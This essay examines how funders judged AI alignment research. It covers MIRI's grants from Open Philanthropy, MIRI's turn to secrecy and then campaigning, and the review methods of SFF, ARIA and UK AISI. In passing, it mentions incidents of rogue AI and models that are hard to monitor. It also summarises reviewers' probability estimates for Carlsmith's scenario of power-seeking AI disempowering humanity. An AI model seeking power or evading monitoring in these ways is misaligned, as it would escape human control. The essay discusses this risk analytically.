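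### One favourable review against several lukewarm ones

In the earlier illustration, a researcher would give a favourable review with a probability of 20% if MIRI had made progress and 10% if it had not. The likelihood ratio is 2, so a single favourable review would raise a funder's probability that MIRI had made progress from 50% to 67%.

That is correct if the funder asked one researcher and would have reported the answer either way. Suppose instead that it asked eight, and the public heard only that one of them was enthusiastic. The probability of finding at least one favourable reviewer is then

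with progress: 1 − 0.8⁸ ≈ 83%

without progress: 1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 57%

The likelihood ratio falls to about 1.5, and the estimate rises only to 59%. The more people a funder asks, the less it means that one of them was impressed:

| Researchers asked | At least one favourable, with progress | At least one favourable, without progress | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% | 2.0 |
| 4 | 59% | 34% | 1.7 |
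| 8 | 83% | 57% | 1.5 |
| 20 | 99% | 88% | 1.1 |

Someone who knows all eight answers can be more exact. If one is favourable and seven are lukewarm, the ratio is 2 × (0.8 ÷ 0.9)⁷, or about 0.88, which is slight evidence against progress. On these figures, it takes six lukewarm reviews to cancel out one favourable review.

Open Philanthropy did not publish how many researchers it approached, but it described this reviewer as the first of such standing to be so enthusiastic, which suggests that it had looked at more than one candidate. The funder could take the number into account when weighing the review, but other donors could not. A few months after the grant, a philosopher of science asked Open Philanthropy how it had evaluated MIRI. It replied that it had relied largely on the reviewer's reasoning, and that it did not have permission to share the reasoning or the reviewer's name.

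There are two good reasons to give the review more weight than this calculation does. The outside academics had not seen logical induction in 2016, so their lukewarm reviews do not directly offset a favourable review of that stronger result. The reviewer may also have been unusually hard to impress. If there were only a 2% chance that such a person would praise work that had made no progress, the likelihood ratio for one review would be 10. Adding seven lukewarm reviews of the same work by equally demanding people would still leave a combined ratio of about 2.4. Whether 2% is closer to the truth than 10% depends on the reviewer's standards and reasons, which Open Philanthropy could not share.

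The philosopher argued that a funder should use a panel, because one reviewer may have a bias or a blind spot. A defender of the grant cited Open Philanthropy's essay on hits-based giving, in which Open Philanthropy said that a funder must be willing to side with particular experts when experts disagree. The defender has a point, because one well-informed enthusiast may be a better guide to the rare project of enormous value than a panel that mildly approves. But a funder who searches for enthusiasts will find more of them the longer the search goes on, and so especially needs to keep count of the people who were not impressed. In 2019 Open Philanthropy did use a committee's combined judgements to set the size of a further grant to MIRI.

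Open Philanthropy increased MIRI's funding in 2017 partly for a reason unrelated to the quality of the research. In 2016 it had made few grants in AI safety, and feared that a large one would look like a stronger endorsement of MIRI than it intended. By October 2017 it had made several more, so it was less worried about this. It had chosen the $500,000 in 2016 partly as a signal, and some increase might have followed even if nobody had reviewed logical induction. Open Philanthropy did not say how much of the extra $750,000 a year was due to each reason.

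MIRI still had to raise the other half of its budget. In late 2017, Dewey and Beckstead were among those recommending MIRI to donors, according to a MIRI newsletter on the Future of Life Institute's website.

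## What happened to MIRI's funding and research after 2017

After 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI much more money, but outsiders could see less of MIRI's research. In November 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its new work private.

### Research kept private by default

In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018) called MIRI's disclosure policy "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep a result internal unless it explicitly decided to release it, usually because it expected the release to have a specific benefit for safety.

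One reason was that ideas about alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. Soares compared interval arithmetic with probability theory. In interval arithmetic, a computer calculates a lower and an upper bound instead of a single rounded number, so the user knows how large the error could be. This does not speed up any calculation, and its inventor could safely share it with everyone. Probability theory cannot recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to how people discovered machine learning. Soares could not tell in advance whether MIRI's ideas would be more like interval arithmetic or probability theory. This worry also made researchers avoid some lines of thought, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared.

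He admitted that the policy had drawbacks. For example, prospective donors would find it harder to know whether MIRI's work was worth supporting, and he expected MIRI to bear the full burden of that. He thought MIRI could manage because money was now less scarce. This was presumably due in part to Open Philanthropy's grant of $1.25 million a year, which followed one favourable review and may have helped MIRI do without further reviews.

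The private programme, begun in 2017, looked for new foundations for AI that people could understand and align from the start, as an alternative to gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments that trains neural networks. MIRI built software to test its ideas, so it could now use good engineers as well as an unusual kind of mathematician. Agent Foundations continued alongside, partly in public. Soares warned that anyone who was not excited by logical induction would probably not be excited by the new work either. Open Philanthropy's advisers had generally not been excited by logical induction, and their opinions had on balance left the funder sceptical.

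Soares was also putting little time into papers by then. He complained that no venue in AI would take a paper reporting that its authors had become slightly less confused about something. He apologised that his papers for academics poorly explained what the confusion had been. This supports the 2016 reviewers who could not see why MIRI's definitions were the right ones.

MIRI still published some research. In its 2018 fundraiser, MIRI described several public results on Agent Foundations as "relatively small" compared with two papers it had not yet released. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) highlighted two larger pieces of theory. Garrabrant's Cartesian frames describe agents without assuming a fixed boundary between an agent and its surroundings. Infra-Bayesianism, by Kosoy and Alex Appel, is about reasoning when the truth may not be among the hypotheses considered. Open Philanthropy's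 reviewers had read an unfinished draft of Kosoy's work on estimating hard computations, and a revised version later appeared in the *Journal of Applied Logics*.

MIRI warned that its public work was not representative of its research, so a reviewer could have read all of it and learned little about the private programme that was MIRI's largest focus. Open Philanthropy could have arranged a confidential review of this programme, as MIRI had presented logical induction to Dewey and Christiano in confidence in 2016. It did not publicly report doing so.

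### A committee sets the figures

In 2019 Open Philanthropy stopped relying on a single programme officer's recommendation to decide the size of its grants to MIRI. According to Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*, it instead consulted a small group of its own staff and trusted outside advisers who knew the organisations. Members read material from the grantees, met to discuss it, and then each voted on how to divide a fixed budget among the grantees, with the option of saving part for later. Open Philanthropy averaged the votes.

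Open Philanthropy averaged the members' votes instead of following the majority, to leave room for individual judgement. For example, if four members voted to give MIRI $3 million and a fifth voted for $10 million, the average would be $4.4 million, which is $1.4 million more than the majority wanted. This suits a funder that is looking for rare, very large successes. However, the average would be the same if all five had voted for $4.4 million. Open Philanthropy named no members and released no individual votes, so another donor could not tell strong disagreement from consensus.

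The committee's members did not need to be able to follow MIRI's mathematics, and the organisations they considered did different kinds of work. They also set grants for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports a community of people trying to do the most good they can. Open Philanthropy explained a $7.5 million award to the Centre in almost the same words it used for MIRI.

Open Philanthropy said it was not giving these grantees the oversight and vetting it ideally would, and that individual donors sometimes thought its investigations had been deeper than they were. It hoped that involving more people would make the grants less dependent on one person's views. In February 2022 it closed the committee and handed the work to two of its grantmaking teams.

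MIRI received a two-year grant of $2,112,500 in the committee's first round, in February 2019. A top-up that November brought the grant to $2,652,500. The 2017 grant also had a payment due in 2019, so Open Philanthropy's support rose from $1.4 million in 2018 to about $2.31 million in 2019, not counting the top-up.

A year later the committee's votes led to a two-year grant of $7,703,750, the largest MIRI had ever received. Good Ventures provided $6,243,750 of it. Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, was to provide the other $1.46 million, but Open Philanthropy ended its partnership with him and other funders paid instead. Including what remained of the 2019 grant, MIRI could expect $4.38 million a year, which was about 60% of its predicted budget and almost three times the largest amount Open Philanthropy had considered in 2016. In 2017 Open Philanthropy had wanted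 MIRI to raise half its budget elsewhere, and it did not explain publicly why it was now willing to pay more than half.

| Grant | Amount | Length | How Open Philanthropy set the amount | Technical reviews it published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | Staff judgement after 17 reviews | 9 |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | Staff judgement after a favourable new review | 0 |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 years | Average of committee votes | 0 |
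| 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years | Average of committee votes | 0 |

The write-ups of the last two grants are each a few sentences long. In both, Open Philanthropy said that it saw "the basic pros and cons" much as it had in earlier write-ups. But those earlier write-ups had assessed Agent Foundations research in detail, and MIRI had since shifted its main effort to other research. The committee may have had good reasons to trust MIRI's people with a new programme, and its members may have known more about it than the public did, but other donors had only the grant amounts to judge by.

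### From research to campaigning

In December 2020, ten months after the largest grant, MIRI reported that the private programme had "largely failed". Soares and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. Soares did not know whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. He still had some hope for the theory, and some staff stayed on to try to rescue the work.

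The papers that Open Philanthropy had sent to reviewers belonged to Agent Foundations, which used different methods and continued, so this failure is not evidence against them. It is some evidence about how well MIRI could forecast its own progress, because Soares had written in 2018 that nobody at MIRI expected the new research to end soon. MIRI deserves credit for announcing the failure, but hardly anyone else could have noticed it.

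In January 2024 Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, said that MIRI would probably prioritize policy and communication over research from then on. MIRI thought alignment researchers were very unlikely to succeed before someone built AI smarter than humans. It had also found the public and policymakers more willing to listen than it expected, especially after the release of ChatGPT. It now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards such AI. One staff member disagreed in a footnote, arguing that research was still MIRI's greater strength and that its experience with Agent Foundations could help produce safety standards for regulators.

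That June, MIRI (2024) announced that Garrabrant and the rest of the Agent Foundations team would leave to work independently. Soares and Yudkowsky had sponsored the team, but as AI advanced they had come to doubt that its work would produce significant results "within the relevant timeframes". MIRI considered giving the team a new focus, or keeping it as a separate group with its own restricted funding, before deciding to part ways.

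MIRI (2025) reported that it had a communications team and a governance team, and did a small amount of technical alignment research. It spent about $7.1 million that year. For 2026 it projected a budget of around $8 million, including $2.3 million for research, a category that covered most of its governance work. Its first fundraiser in six years raised just over $1.8 million against a target of $6 million. MIRI had said it did not know how many of its past funders would also pay for campaigning.

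During the fundraiser, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum asked for a list of MIRI's recent outputs, what each had cost, which projects had succeeded, and how MIRI could tell. A MIRI employee replied that MIRI wanted the freedom to try many unusual things without justifying each one exhaustively, and that donors who preferred to buy a known product should give it less. Speaking personally, the employee called Agent Foundations "a slam dunk at the time" and said that a later research push had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing.

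By 2026 MIRI said on its website that its efforts had failed to prevent "the current emergency" and that the only reasonable response was to stop AI development until someone solved the alignment problem. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) introduced AI StopWatch, a channel for AI news and analysis. In October MIRI updated a memo on China's willingness to discuss international rules for AI.

### The 2016 doubts ten years later

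In 2016, Open Philanthropy's advisers agreed that MIRI's work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Deep learning is the training of large neural networks on data, and transformative AI would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Ten of those 20 years have passed, and all the leading AI systems use deep learning.

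MIRI had expected less of neural networks. In the forum discussion, a critic quoted a book review by Clara Collier, who wrote that Yudkowsky had been highly sceptical of them for years and had since admitted the mistake. MIRI's employee answered that the type of AI had never been crucial, because any sufficiently capable system would be very hard to make safe. This is a reasonable defence of MIRI's warnings, but not of HRAD. An exact theory of how to reason is most useful to someone designing a system's reasoning, whereas developers today train their systems without specifying how they should reason. Much of Dewey's hope for HRAD had depended on the chance that advanced AI would not look like the machine learning of 2017.

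MIRI's leaders also ended up partly agreeing with the advisers. They gave up on Agent Foundations because progress was too slow, whereas the advisers had mostly doubted that even a finished theory would make AI safer. The shortage of time is enough to explain why the work has not helped yet, so whether a finished theory would help remains an open question.

Dewey was right that his preferred approach, learning to reason from humans, would suit existing methods. Developers trained ChatGPT and similar assistants partly on human demonstrations and ratings, without first having to solve logical uncertainty.

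The evidence supports him less on whether such training makes AI safe. Trained models in 2026 are still imperfectly aligned and hard to monitor. In its latest updates, MIRI mentions a series of incidents involving rogue AI, and calls for a possible slowdown from the heads of AI companies and more than a thousand employees. According to the OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), Jacob Coxon left Anthropic because he feared that leading firms were racing irresponsibly towards superintelligence. Anthropic's head of alignment then admitted that the company had no clear solution for aligning such systems.

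This weakens the case for relying on human feedback alone, but it does not show that HRAD would have done better. By Dewey's figures, the complete failure of other approaches would have raised the chance that HRAD would be very helpful only from 10% to 20%. Flaws in current models are some evidence, but not conclusive evidence, for his worry about learned reasoning in systems far more capable than people.

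His 10% estimate cannot be scored because it assumed a mature HRAD, and HRAD never matured. The grants are nearly as hard to judge. The four in the table total about $14.6 million, and much of the later money supported the private programme. One failure cannot show that a funder looking for rare successes estimated the odds badly. Judging that would require comparing the results of many such grants with the estimates Open Philanthropy made before each one.

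### Later uses and remaining defenders

Theorists have made some use of logical induction since 2016. Abram Demski, then at MIRI, drew on it in "Radical Probabilism", a 2020 essay on the idea that a rational person can change their probabilities without first becoming certain of some new fact. He conceded that the essay could be read as merely explaining logical induction, though he thought it pointed to an important change of perspective. Soares had never expected logical induction to have practical use, and wrote in 2018 that machine learning researchers were not using it and were not supposed to. He valued it because it gave a theory of sensible probabilities for mathematical facts, when a few years earlier nobody could write down any such theory.

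Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, credited logical induction with addressing several problems in philosophy and probability. But they also observed that none of the academic disciplines related to HRAD had embraced or fully evaluated the work. They found that its supporters were making at least four different arguments, sometimes without saying which:

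| Argument | What HRAD would provide | Who has defended it | An objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some useful knowledge, for example of how flawed decision-making could make AI fail | Wei Dai | The knowledge may also help people build more powerful AI |
| Deconfusion | Clearer concepts, without which alignment is hopeless | Soares, Yudkowsky, Demski | Other safety research also clarifies concepts, and an inexact theory may not help engineers |
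| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build a safe system from the ground up | Demski, who expects it to be possible | Good reasoning may be too messy for an exact theory |
| Prediction | A theory exact enough to predict roughly what any agent will do | John Wentworth | An exact theory may not exist, or may not help |

Dai took the objection to his own argument seriously enough to stop working on decision theory.

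The success of deep learning weakens the argument from precise specification most, because developers have found a way to build powerful systems without such a theory. It weakens the argument from prediction less, since a theory for prediction would have to cover neural networks that nobody understands from the inside. But that theory would also have to work for every agent that anyone might build, whereas precise specification requires a theory that works for at least one safe design. Rice and Manheim knew of no MIRI researcher who had argued for HRAD on the basis of prediction.

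Deconfusion does not depend on how people build AI, but outsiders can hardly check it. Soares acknowledged in 2018 that, for the moment, people had to recognise it "mostly via abstract arguments", with little support from demonstrations. Funders therefore have the same difficulty judging whether the research is working as they had in 2016.

Some of the researchers wanted to continue anyway. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Abram Demski (2024) wrote that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not yet secured funding, but was returning to the research. A member of MIRI said its leaders had too little hope in Agent Foundations to keep supporting it, but personally thought it was good on balance that the work existed. One commenter was helping the team look for a new host institution and wanted the research to be ready in case AI systems could soon help with it. If they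 can, the slowness that discouraged MIRI's leaders will matter less, but the researchers will still need to address the advisers' doubts about relevance.

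## How funders have had alignment work reviewed since 2019

The Agent Foundations researchers who left MIRI in 2024 had to look for money from funders who no longer judged research the way Open Philanthropy had in 2016. Some funders ask a few trusted people to divide a budget between organisations. Others publish a list of problems and ask experts to assess proposals for working on them. Open Philanthropy also paid outsiders to review one of its own arguments about how dangerous advanced AI is.

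### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-process

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, supports AI safety and other causes through the S-process, short for "simulation process". The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2019-Q4 S-process recommendations announcement* describes an early version that ran on a spreadsheet.

People called recommenders evaluate organisations, or separate projects within them. They don't give each applicant a mark. They state how much good each further dollar would do there, which usually falls as the organisation gets more money. Suppose a funder has $400,000 and two recommenders, Ana and Ben, who score the value of each successive $100,000 for organisations X and Y:

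| | X: first | X: second | X: third | Y: first | Y: second | Y: third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Ben | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Average | 4 | 3 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |

In a simplified version of the process, the funder trusts Ana and Ben equally and lets them take turns giving away $100,000 at a time. Ana gives to X and Ben gives to Y. Ana scores a second $100,000 for X at 6 and a second $100,000 for Y at 4, so she chooses X again. Ben chooses Y again, and each organisation gets $200,000. If the funder had followed the average scores instead, Y would have received $300,000 and X only $100,000. Ben cannot stop Ana from giving her share to X.

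The Survival and Flourishing Fund's software uses continuous curves instead of three steps. The funder also draws a curve for each recommender, which describes how much he values letting that person allocate the next dollar. If he trusted Ben more and gave him three of the four turns, Y would get $300,000 after all. Recommenders discuss their evaluations and revise them until the last meeting. The fund has used approval voting to choose which applications they discuss. In recent rounds, the funder could also adjust the final amounts himself.

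A weakness of the method is that a recommender can gain by hiding enthusiasm for an organisation that someone else will fund. Suppose Ana really scored the first $100,000 for Y at 9. If she were honest, she would spend her first turn on Y, and X would get $100,000 and Y $300,000, which she would score at 24. If she pretended to care less about Y and left it to Ben, each organisation would get $200,000, which she would score at 27.

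The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) reports that twelve recommenders in three groups, nine of whom agreed to be named, allotted $34.33 million. About a tenth of the money was allotted by an artificial thirteenth recommender, which the fund created by averaging everyone's curves. The rest of the process favours applications that "at least one Recommender is excited to fund". Open Philanthropy also gave weight to a single reviewer's enthusiasm in 2017, when it raised its annual support for MIRI to two and a half times the previous level, largely because of one review. In the S-process, however, the funder decides in advance how much influence each recommender will have.

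MIRI's result shows how much can depend on a few people. The fund recommended $1,607,000 for MIRI, and 97% of that came from the three recommenders in the group concerned with freedom. The six in the main group recommended only $46,000. Soares and MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, were both in the main group, and the announcement does not explain how the fund handled their conflict of interest. The money was for MIRI as a whole, which by then did mostly policy and communication, so the recommendation was not a judgement of Agent Foundations. MIRI would receive $1,392,000 of the total only if it raised the same amount from other donors by the end of 2025. The software raises the evaluations of applicants who accept such a condition, so the sum is even harder to interpret as a judgement of quality.

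In the same round, the fund recommended $258,000 for research led by John Wentworth, one of HRAD's defenders, and $244,000 for two projects of a new Agent Foundations Field Network. Researchers could therefore still get some funding for Agent Foundations work outside MIRI, although the fund did not publish technical reasons for these amounts.

Most of the recommenders are not specialists in the work they fund. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists the bloggers Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz among them. Recommenders also have little time for each application. Under the 2026 rules, an applicant normally qualifies by first winning a small early grant from one of a group of trusted individuals, and recommenders only have to skim each application that qualifies. They can study some in much more depth, but the rules don't require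 anything near the 100 hours that Dewey spent on HRAD.

The fund publishes how much each group recommended for each organisation. Recommenders may publish their own inputs if they protect other people's anonymity and the applicants' privacy, and they can publicly disown a recommendation. In 2025, two recommendations were each publicly disowned by at least one recommender. Other donors therefore learn the reasons for a grant only if someone chooses to write them down.

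### The reviews of Carlsmith's argument

In April 2021 Joe Carlsmith, a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, completed a draft report on whether AI systems that seek power could cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021) was part of Open Philanthropy's investigations into the beliefs behind its grants, but he gave the conclusions as his own. He divided the argument into six premises and estimated the probability of each on the assumption that the earlier ones were true. The product of his estimates was

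0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%

Open Philanthropy then asked philosophers, AI safety researchers and others to review the draft and give their own probabilities. Twelve reviewers allowed Open Philanthropy to publish their reviews, ten under their names. An economist also wrote a review but declined to have it published in the same form. Later, Open Philanthropy paid for a second review by superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions.

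| Premise | Carlsmith | Range among the twelve | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans and understands its strategic situation, at a feasible cost | 65% | 10% to over 99% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 20% to 90% | 90% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 0.1% to 80% | 58% |
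| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 10% to 95% | 25% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | Under 1% to 95% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 50% to 98% | 40% |
| All of the above | 5% | 0.00002% to over 77% | 1% |

The ranges for single premises leave out Soares's answers where he grouped premises. The range for the last premise also leaves out one reviewer who may have misread that premise.

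Soares gave the highest overall estimate, more than 77%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he called the report clear and well reasoned but thought its 5% estimate was much too low. Daniel Kokotajlo gave 65%, Eli Lifland 30%, Ben Levinstein 12%, Neel Nanda 9%, Christian Tarsney 3.5%, David Wallace 2%, Leopold Aschenbrenner 0.5% and Ben Garfinkel 0.4%. The two anonymous reviewers gave 2% and less than 0.001%. David Thorstad gave the lowest estimate, 0.00002%. The median was a little under 3%, and the highest estimate was almost four million times the lowest.

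The reviewers' estimates varied widely, but because most of them answered the same questions, readers can see where they disagree. Thorstad wanted a better argument that AI systems with many different goals would all have reason to seek power, and gave the third premise a probability of 0.1%. If Carlsmith had accepted that figure and kept his other five, his total would have fallen from 5% to about 0.01%. Wallace mainly doubted that anyone would build such systems by 2070. Aschenbrenner thought people could correct misaligned systems relatively easily, and that the values of any they failed to correct would probably be only slightly wrong. A funder could look for evidence on each of these points separately. The 2016 reviewers had no common set of questions with numerical answers, so their disagreements are harder to locate.

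Multiplying the probabilities of separate premises can also understate the risk. Kokotajlo's estimates for the six premises multiply to 44%, well below his overall estimate of 65%. He and Soares worried that dividing an argument into many steps biases the total downwards. People may forget to assume that all the earlier premises are true, or may hesitate to give any single step a probability close to 100%. A catastrophe could also happen even if one of the premises is false, and multiplying the six would leave out that possibility.

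Open Philanthropy paid $231,000 for the superforecasters' review, almost half of what it gave MIRI in 2016. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, first had 21 superforecasters answer separately, and their median overall estimate was 0.3%. They then discussed the questions as a team, other superforecasters joined in, and by May 2023 the median had risen to 1%.

Carlsmith had raised his own estimate too. A year after writing the draft, he put it at more than 10%, according to *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a later summary of his report. In *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he wrote that the superforecasters had lowered his confidence only somewhat. Their written arguments had not moved him much, he was unsure how far to trust their record on such distant questions, and he had already expected many thoughtful people to give lower figures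 than his.

Carlsmith acknowledged that if higher estimates from reviewers would have made him more confident, lower ones should make him less confident. How much less depended on how strongly he had expected low estimates, and he had not written down a forecast beforehand. Beckstead, by contrast, had asked MIRI for its predictions in 2016 before the reviews came in. An organisation that commissions a review of its own argument has just as much need to record predictions in advance.

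The Carlsmith reviews are the most open that Open Philanthropy published on AI risk. They include most of the reviewers' names, nearly all their numerical estimates and some of Carlsmith's replies. However, the reviewers assessed one of the funder's own arguments, not a grantee's research agenda, so the reviews bear only in a general way on the relevance of research. If the risk is 1% instead of 5%, research that removes a given share of it is worth a fifth as much, other things being equal. That reduction is the same for a theory of logical uncertainty as for experiments on neural networks, so the risk estimate cannot help a funder choose between them.

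### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government funder of ambitious research, appoints a director for each programme to choose a goal and assemble projects to reach it. David Dalrymple was the first director of its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. He wanted to show that advanced AI could do valuable work with a mathematical guarantee of safety in places where mistakes are dangerous, such as power grids.

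Experts from inside and outside ARIA advise the director on proposals. Under ARIA's general rules (ARIA, 2024), applicants first submit a concept paper of no more than three pages. The director and at least one external reviewer read it, and ARIA then encourages or discourages a full proposal before the applicant spends weeks writing one.

For the part of the programme that dealt with machine learning, ARIA used a different first round. It offered to pay up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals, and would then give £18 million to a single non-profit organisation. ARIA's rules for choosing the first teams had these main steps:

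1. Staff check each proposal's eligibility and whether it fits the call. To reject one at this stage for poor quality, the director and a technical member of staff must each independently conclude that it is too weak.
2. The director and at least three other experts score the rest. At least two of the experts must come from outside ARIA.
3. They all meet to discuss each proposal, and the director can put further questions to applicants.
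4. The director recommends a set of projects and defends the choice at a formal meeting. ARIA's chief executive gives final approval.

No reviewer can advance or reject a proposal, and the final score is an overall opinion rather than a sum or average. ARIA expects good proposals to be outstanding in some ways and weak in others. A proposal that scores 9, 9 and 3 on three criteria has the same average as one that scores 7 on all three, but a director looking for a breakthrough may have good reason to prefer the first. A director can also choose projects that complement each other, a quality that scores for individual proposals don't measure.

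ARIA has stricter rules on conflicts of interest than Open Philanthropy seems to have had in 2016. External reviewers must pass a conflict check, and a director with a conflict must leave the decision to someone else and cannot see the proposal. A drawback is that such rules would probably have excluded Christiano in 2016, and he was the adviser who had thought longest about MIRI's topics.

The winners included Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher whose work had gone to the 2016 reviewers. Open Philanthropy's reviewers had disagreed widely about her unfinished draft, *Optimal Predictors*. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists her project on a mathematical theory of learning for AI safety, now marked as closed. ARIA publishes its selection rules and describes the projects it funds, but the list has no reviewers' comments, so readers cannot tell whether ARIA's experts also disagreed about her project.

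ARIA made its largest decision about the programme without this procedure when it abandoned the £18 million competition in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the newest AI models had exceeded his expectations for a year, and that measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had shown the same trend. He now expected developers to create many of the capabilities he needed anyway. He told the programme's technical specialist, Nora Ammann, and ARIA's chief technology officer that he would probably choose none of the applicants. The technology officer asked why they should not stop at once, and the chief executive agreed to stop during a call.

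Dalrymple mentioned no outside review of this decision. One probably would not have helped much, because the applicants' quality was no longer the issue and METR's data came from outside ARIA. Stopping early also spared reviewers from assessing proposals that would probably all fail. However, the decision depended on a forecast that other AI developers would solve a safety programme's problems without its money. Outside experts could have tested that forecast, much as the superforecasters had tested Carlsmith's.

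According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency later dropped a second round of grants for uses such as energy networks and turned mainly to cybersecurity, again because AI was advancing faster than it had projected. Dalrymple became an adviser and Ammann took over as director. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme plan of May 2026, moved the £18 million to software tools for checking AI's work. Her second reason for the new direction was that governments had become less likely to agree that powerful AI should work only through systems that check its actions. She invited feedback on the plan but did not describe any formal review.

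Under the new cybersecurity grants, according to the funding page of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, teams will build software with computer-checked proofs of its main security properties, and a separate team will then attack it. This test can expose a false assumption that the proof left out, even if every reviewer liked the proposal. It needs working software, so nobody could have used it on Agent Foundations in 2016, when no working system had been built on that research.

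### Coefficient Giving's own grantmakers

Open Philanthropy also began to ask for proposals on chosen topics. Early in 2025 it opened a call for technical AI safety research and planned to spend about $40 million. Applicants first sent a short expression of interest, and the funder invited the promising ones to submit a full proposal. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving later that year.

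Coefficient Giving relied mainly on its own technical grantmakers, rather than a standing panel of outside academics, to assess proposals. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, an advertisement for a fellowship in that team, describes some of their work. Grantmakers investigate applications and write up their conclusions. They also look for gaps in the field, encourage people to fill them and help to found new organisations. Fellows lead investigations jointly with a mentor. The team prefers fellows with research papers or other technical experience in AI safety, though this matters somewhat less for generalists.

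Outside experts have more influence before the call opens. Writing part of a call usually involves studying the literature at length and talking with many people outside the organisation. Grantmakers also interview experts about whether a possible project is important, neglected and feasible. The experts therefore help decide which questions to fund, and staff then decide who gets the money. The outside academics had no such role in the 2016 review.

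The amount of grantmaking alone makes the 2016 method hard to repeat. In 2016 Open Philanthropy obtained 17 reviews while considering a grant of up to $3 million over two years. At that rate, the more than $150 million in grants the team made in 2025 would have required more than 850 reviews, and qualified reviewers are scarce. A technical grantmaker can compare many applications and remember how earlier projects turned out, which an academic who reads a single paper cannot do. But applicants and other donors have to trust the grantmaker's judgement, and a mistaken view of what matters can affect every grant in the portfolio.

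### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with other governments, charities and AI companies. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first round received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI announced the winners in February 2026.

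| Stage | Applications remaining | Share of previous stage | Share of all applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expression of interest | 800 or more | | 100% |
| Shortlist | 101 | About 13% | About 13% |
| Funded | 60 | 59% | About 7.5% |

AISI said only that it received more than 800 applications, so the true shares of all applications are slightly lower. The first stage was by far the harder one, since seven of every eight applicants failed there and most of those who passed it won a grant.

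Applicants had to make their case briefly at that stage. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed 500 words to explain the problem and the proposed solution, 500 for the expected results and timetable, and 200 for the budget. They could also list up to five earlier pieces of work. AISI assessed every application on five criteria:

- Relevance: does the research address the project's priorities?
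- Feasibility: can the applicants carry out the plan with the time and money they request?
- Innovation: does it go beyond a small improvement on existing work?
- Actionability: will it have tangible results that others can use?
- Team: do the applicants have the skills and resources to deliver it?

Under the guidance, this stage was to take one week. If 800 applicants had each used the full 1,200 words, the reviewers would have had to read almost a million words, not counting any earlier work. At that speed they could pick out plainly unsuitable proposals, but could hardly check whether an unfamiliar mathematical idea was sound.

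Each shortlisted applicant then had about four weeks to develop a full proposal with a research sponsor, an expert who helped to strengthen it. This partly addresses MIRI's complaint in 2016 that nobody could appreciate its work without a long conversation. An economist or physicist new to alignment can learn from the sponsor why a problem matters and which shortcuts would make the answer useless. Sponsors did not judge the proposals. Expert reviewers assessed them in depth before they went to a moderation board, and the guidance required the final panel to be independent of the sponsors.

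That separation keeps a sponsor's attachment to the proposal from influencing the verdict, but the people who decide were not part of the conversation. Open Philanthropy did the opposite in 2016, when Dewey talked to MIRI for many hours and then joined the meeting to assess it.

Funders can have interests of their own. UK AISI allowed every member of the coalition to review and score applications by its own criteria. Anthropic was a member from the start, and OpenAI later provided £5.6 million of the £27 million total. AI companies know a lot about the systems researchers want to make safe, but they also have a commercial interest in which risks get attention. AISI did not report how any member scored the applications, or whether a company's scores changed a decision.

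The researchers funded by the Alignment Project came from a wider range of fields than MIRI's reviewers had. Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, economists at Yale and MIT, are studying how rules and incentives could keep deployed AI systems safe. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method that might make it easier to predict what a model will become. In 2016 Open Philanthropy paid outside academics to review alignment research, whereas the Alignment Project pays academics to do the research themselves, which may make some of them better reviewers.

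Agent Foundations would have only partly suited the project's grant criteria. The project supports mathematics and learning theory, and its guidance welcomed people from any field. But MIRI would have had to promise tangible results within the life of a funded project and explain how others could apply them, and its theory was meant for systems that might be decades away. A small part of the agenda, such as the proof software in *Proof-Producing Reflection*, would have suited the criteria much better than the whole.

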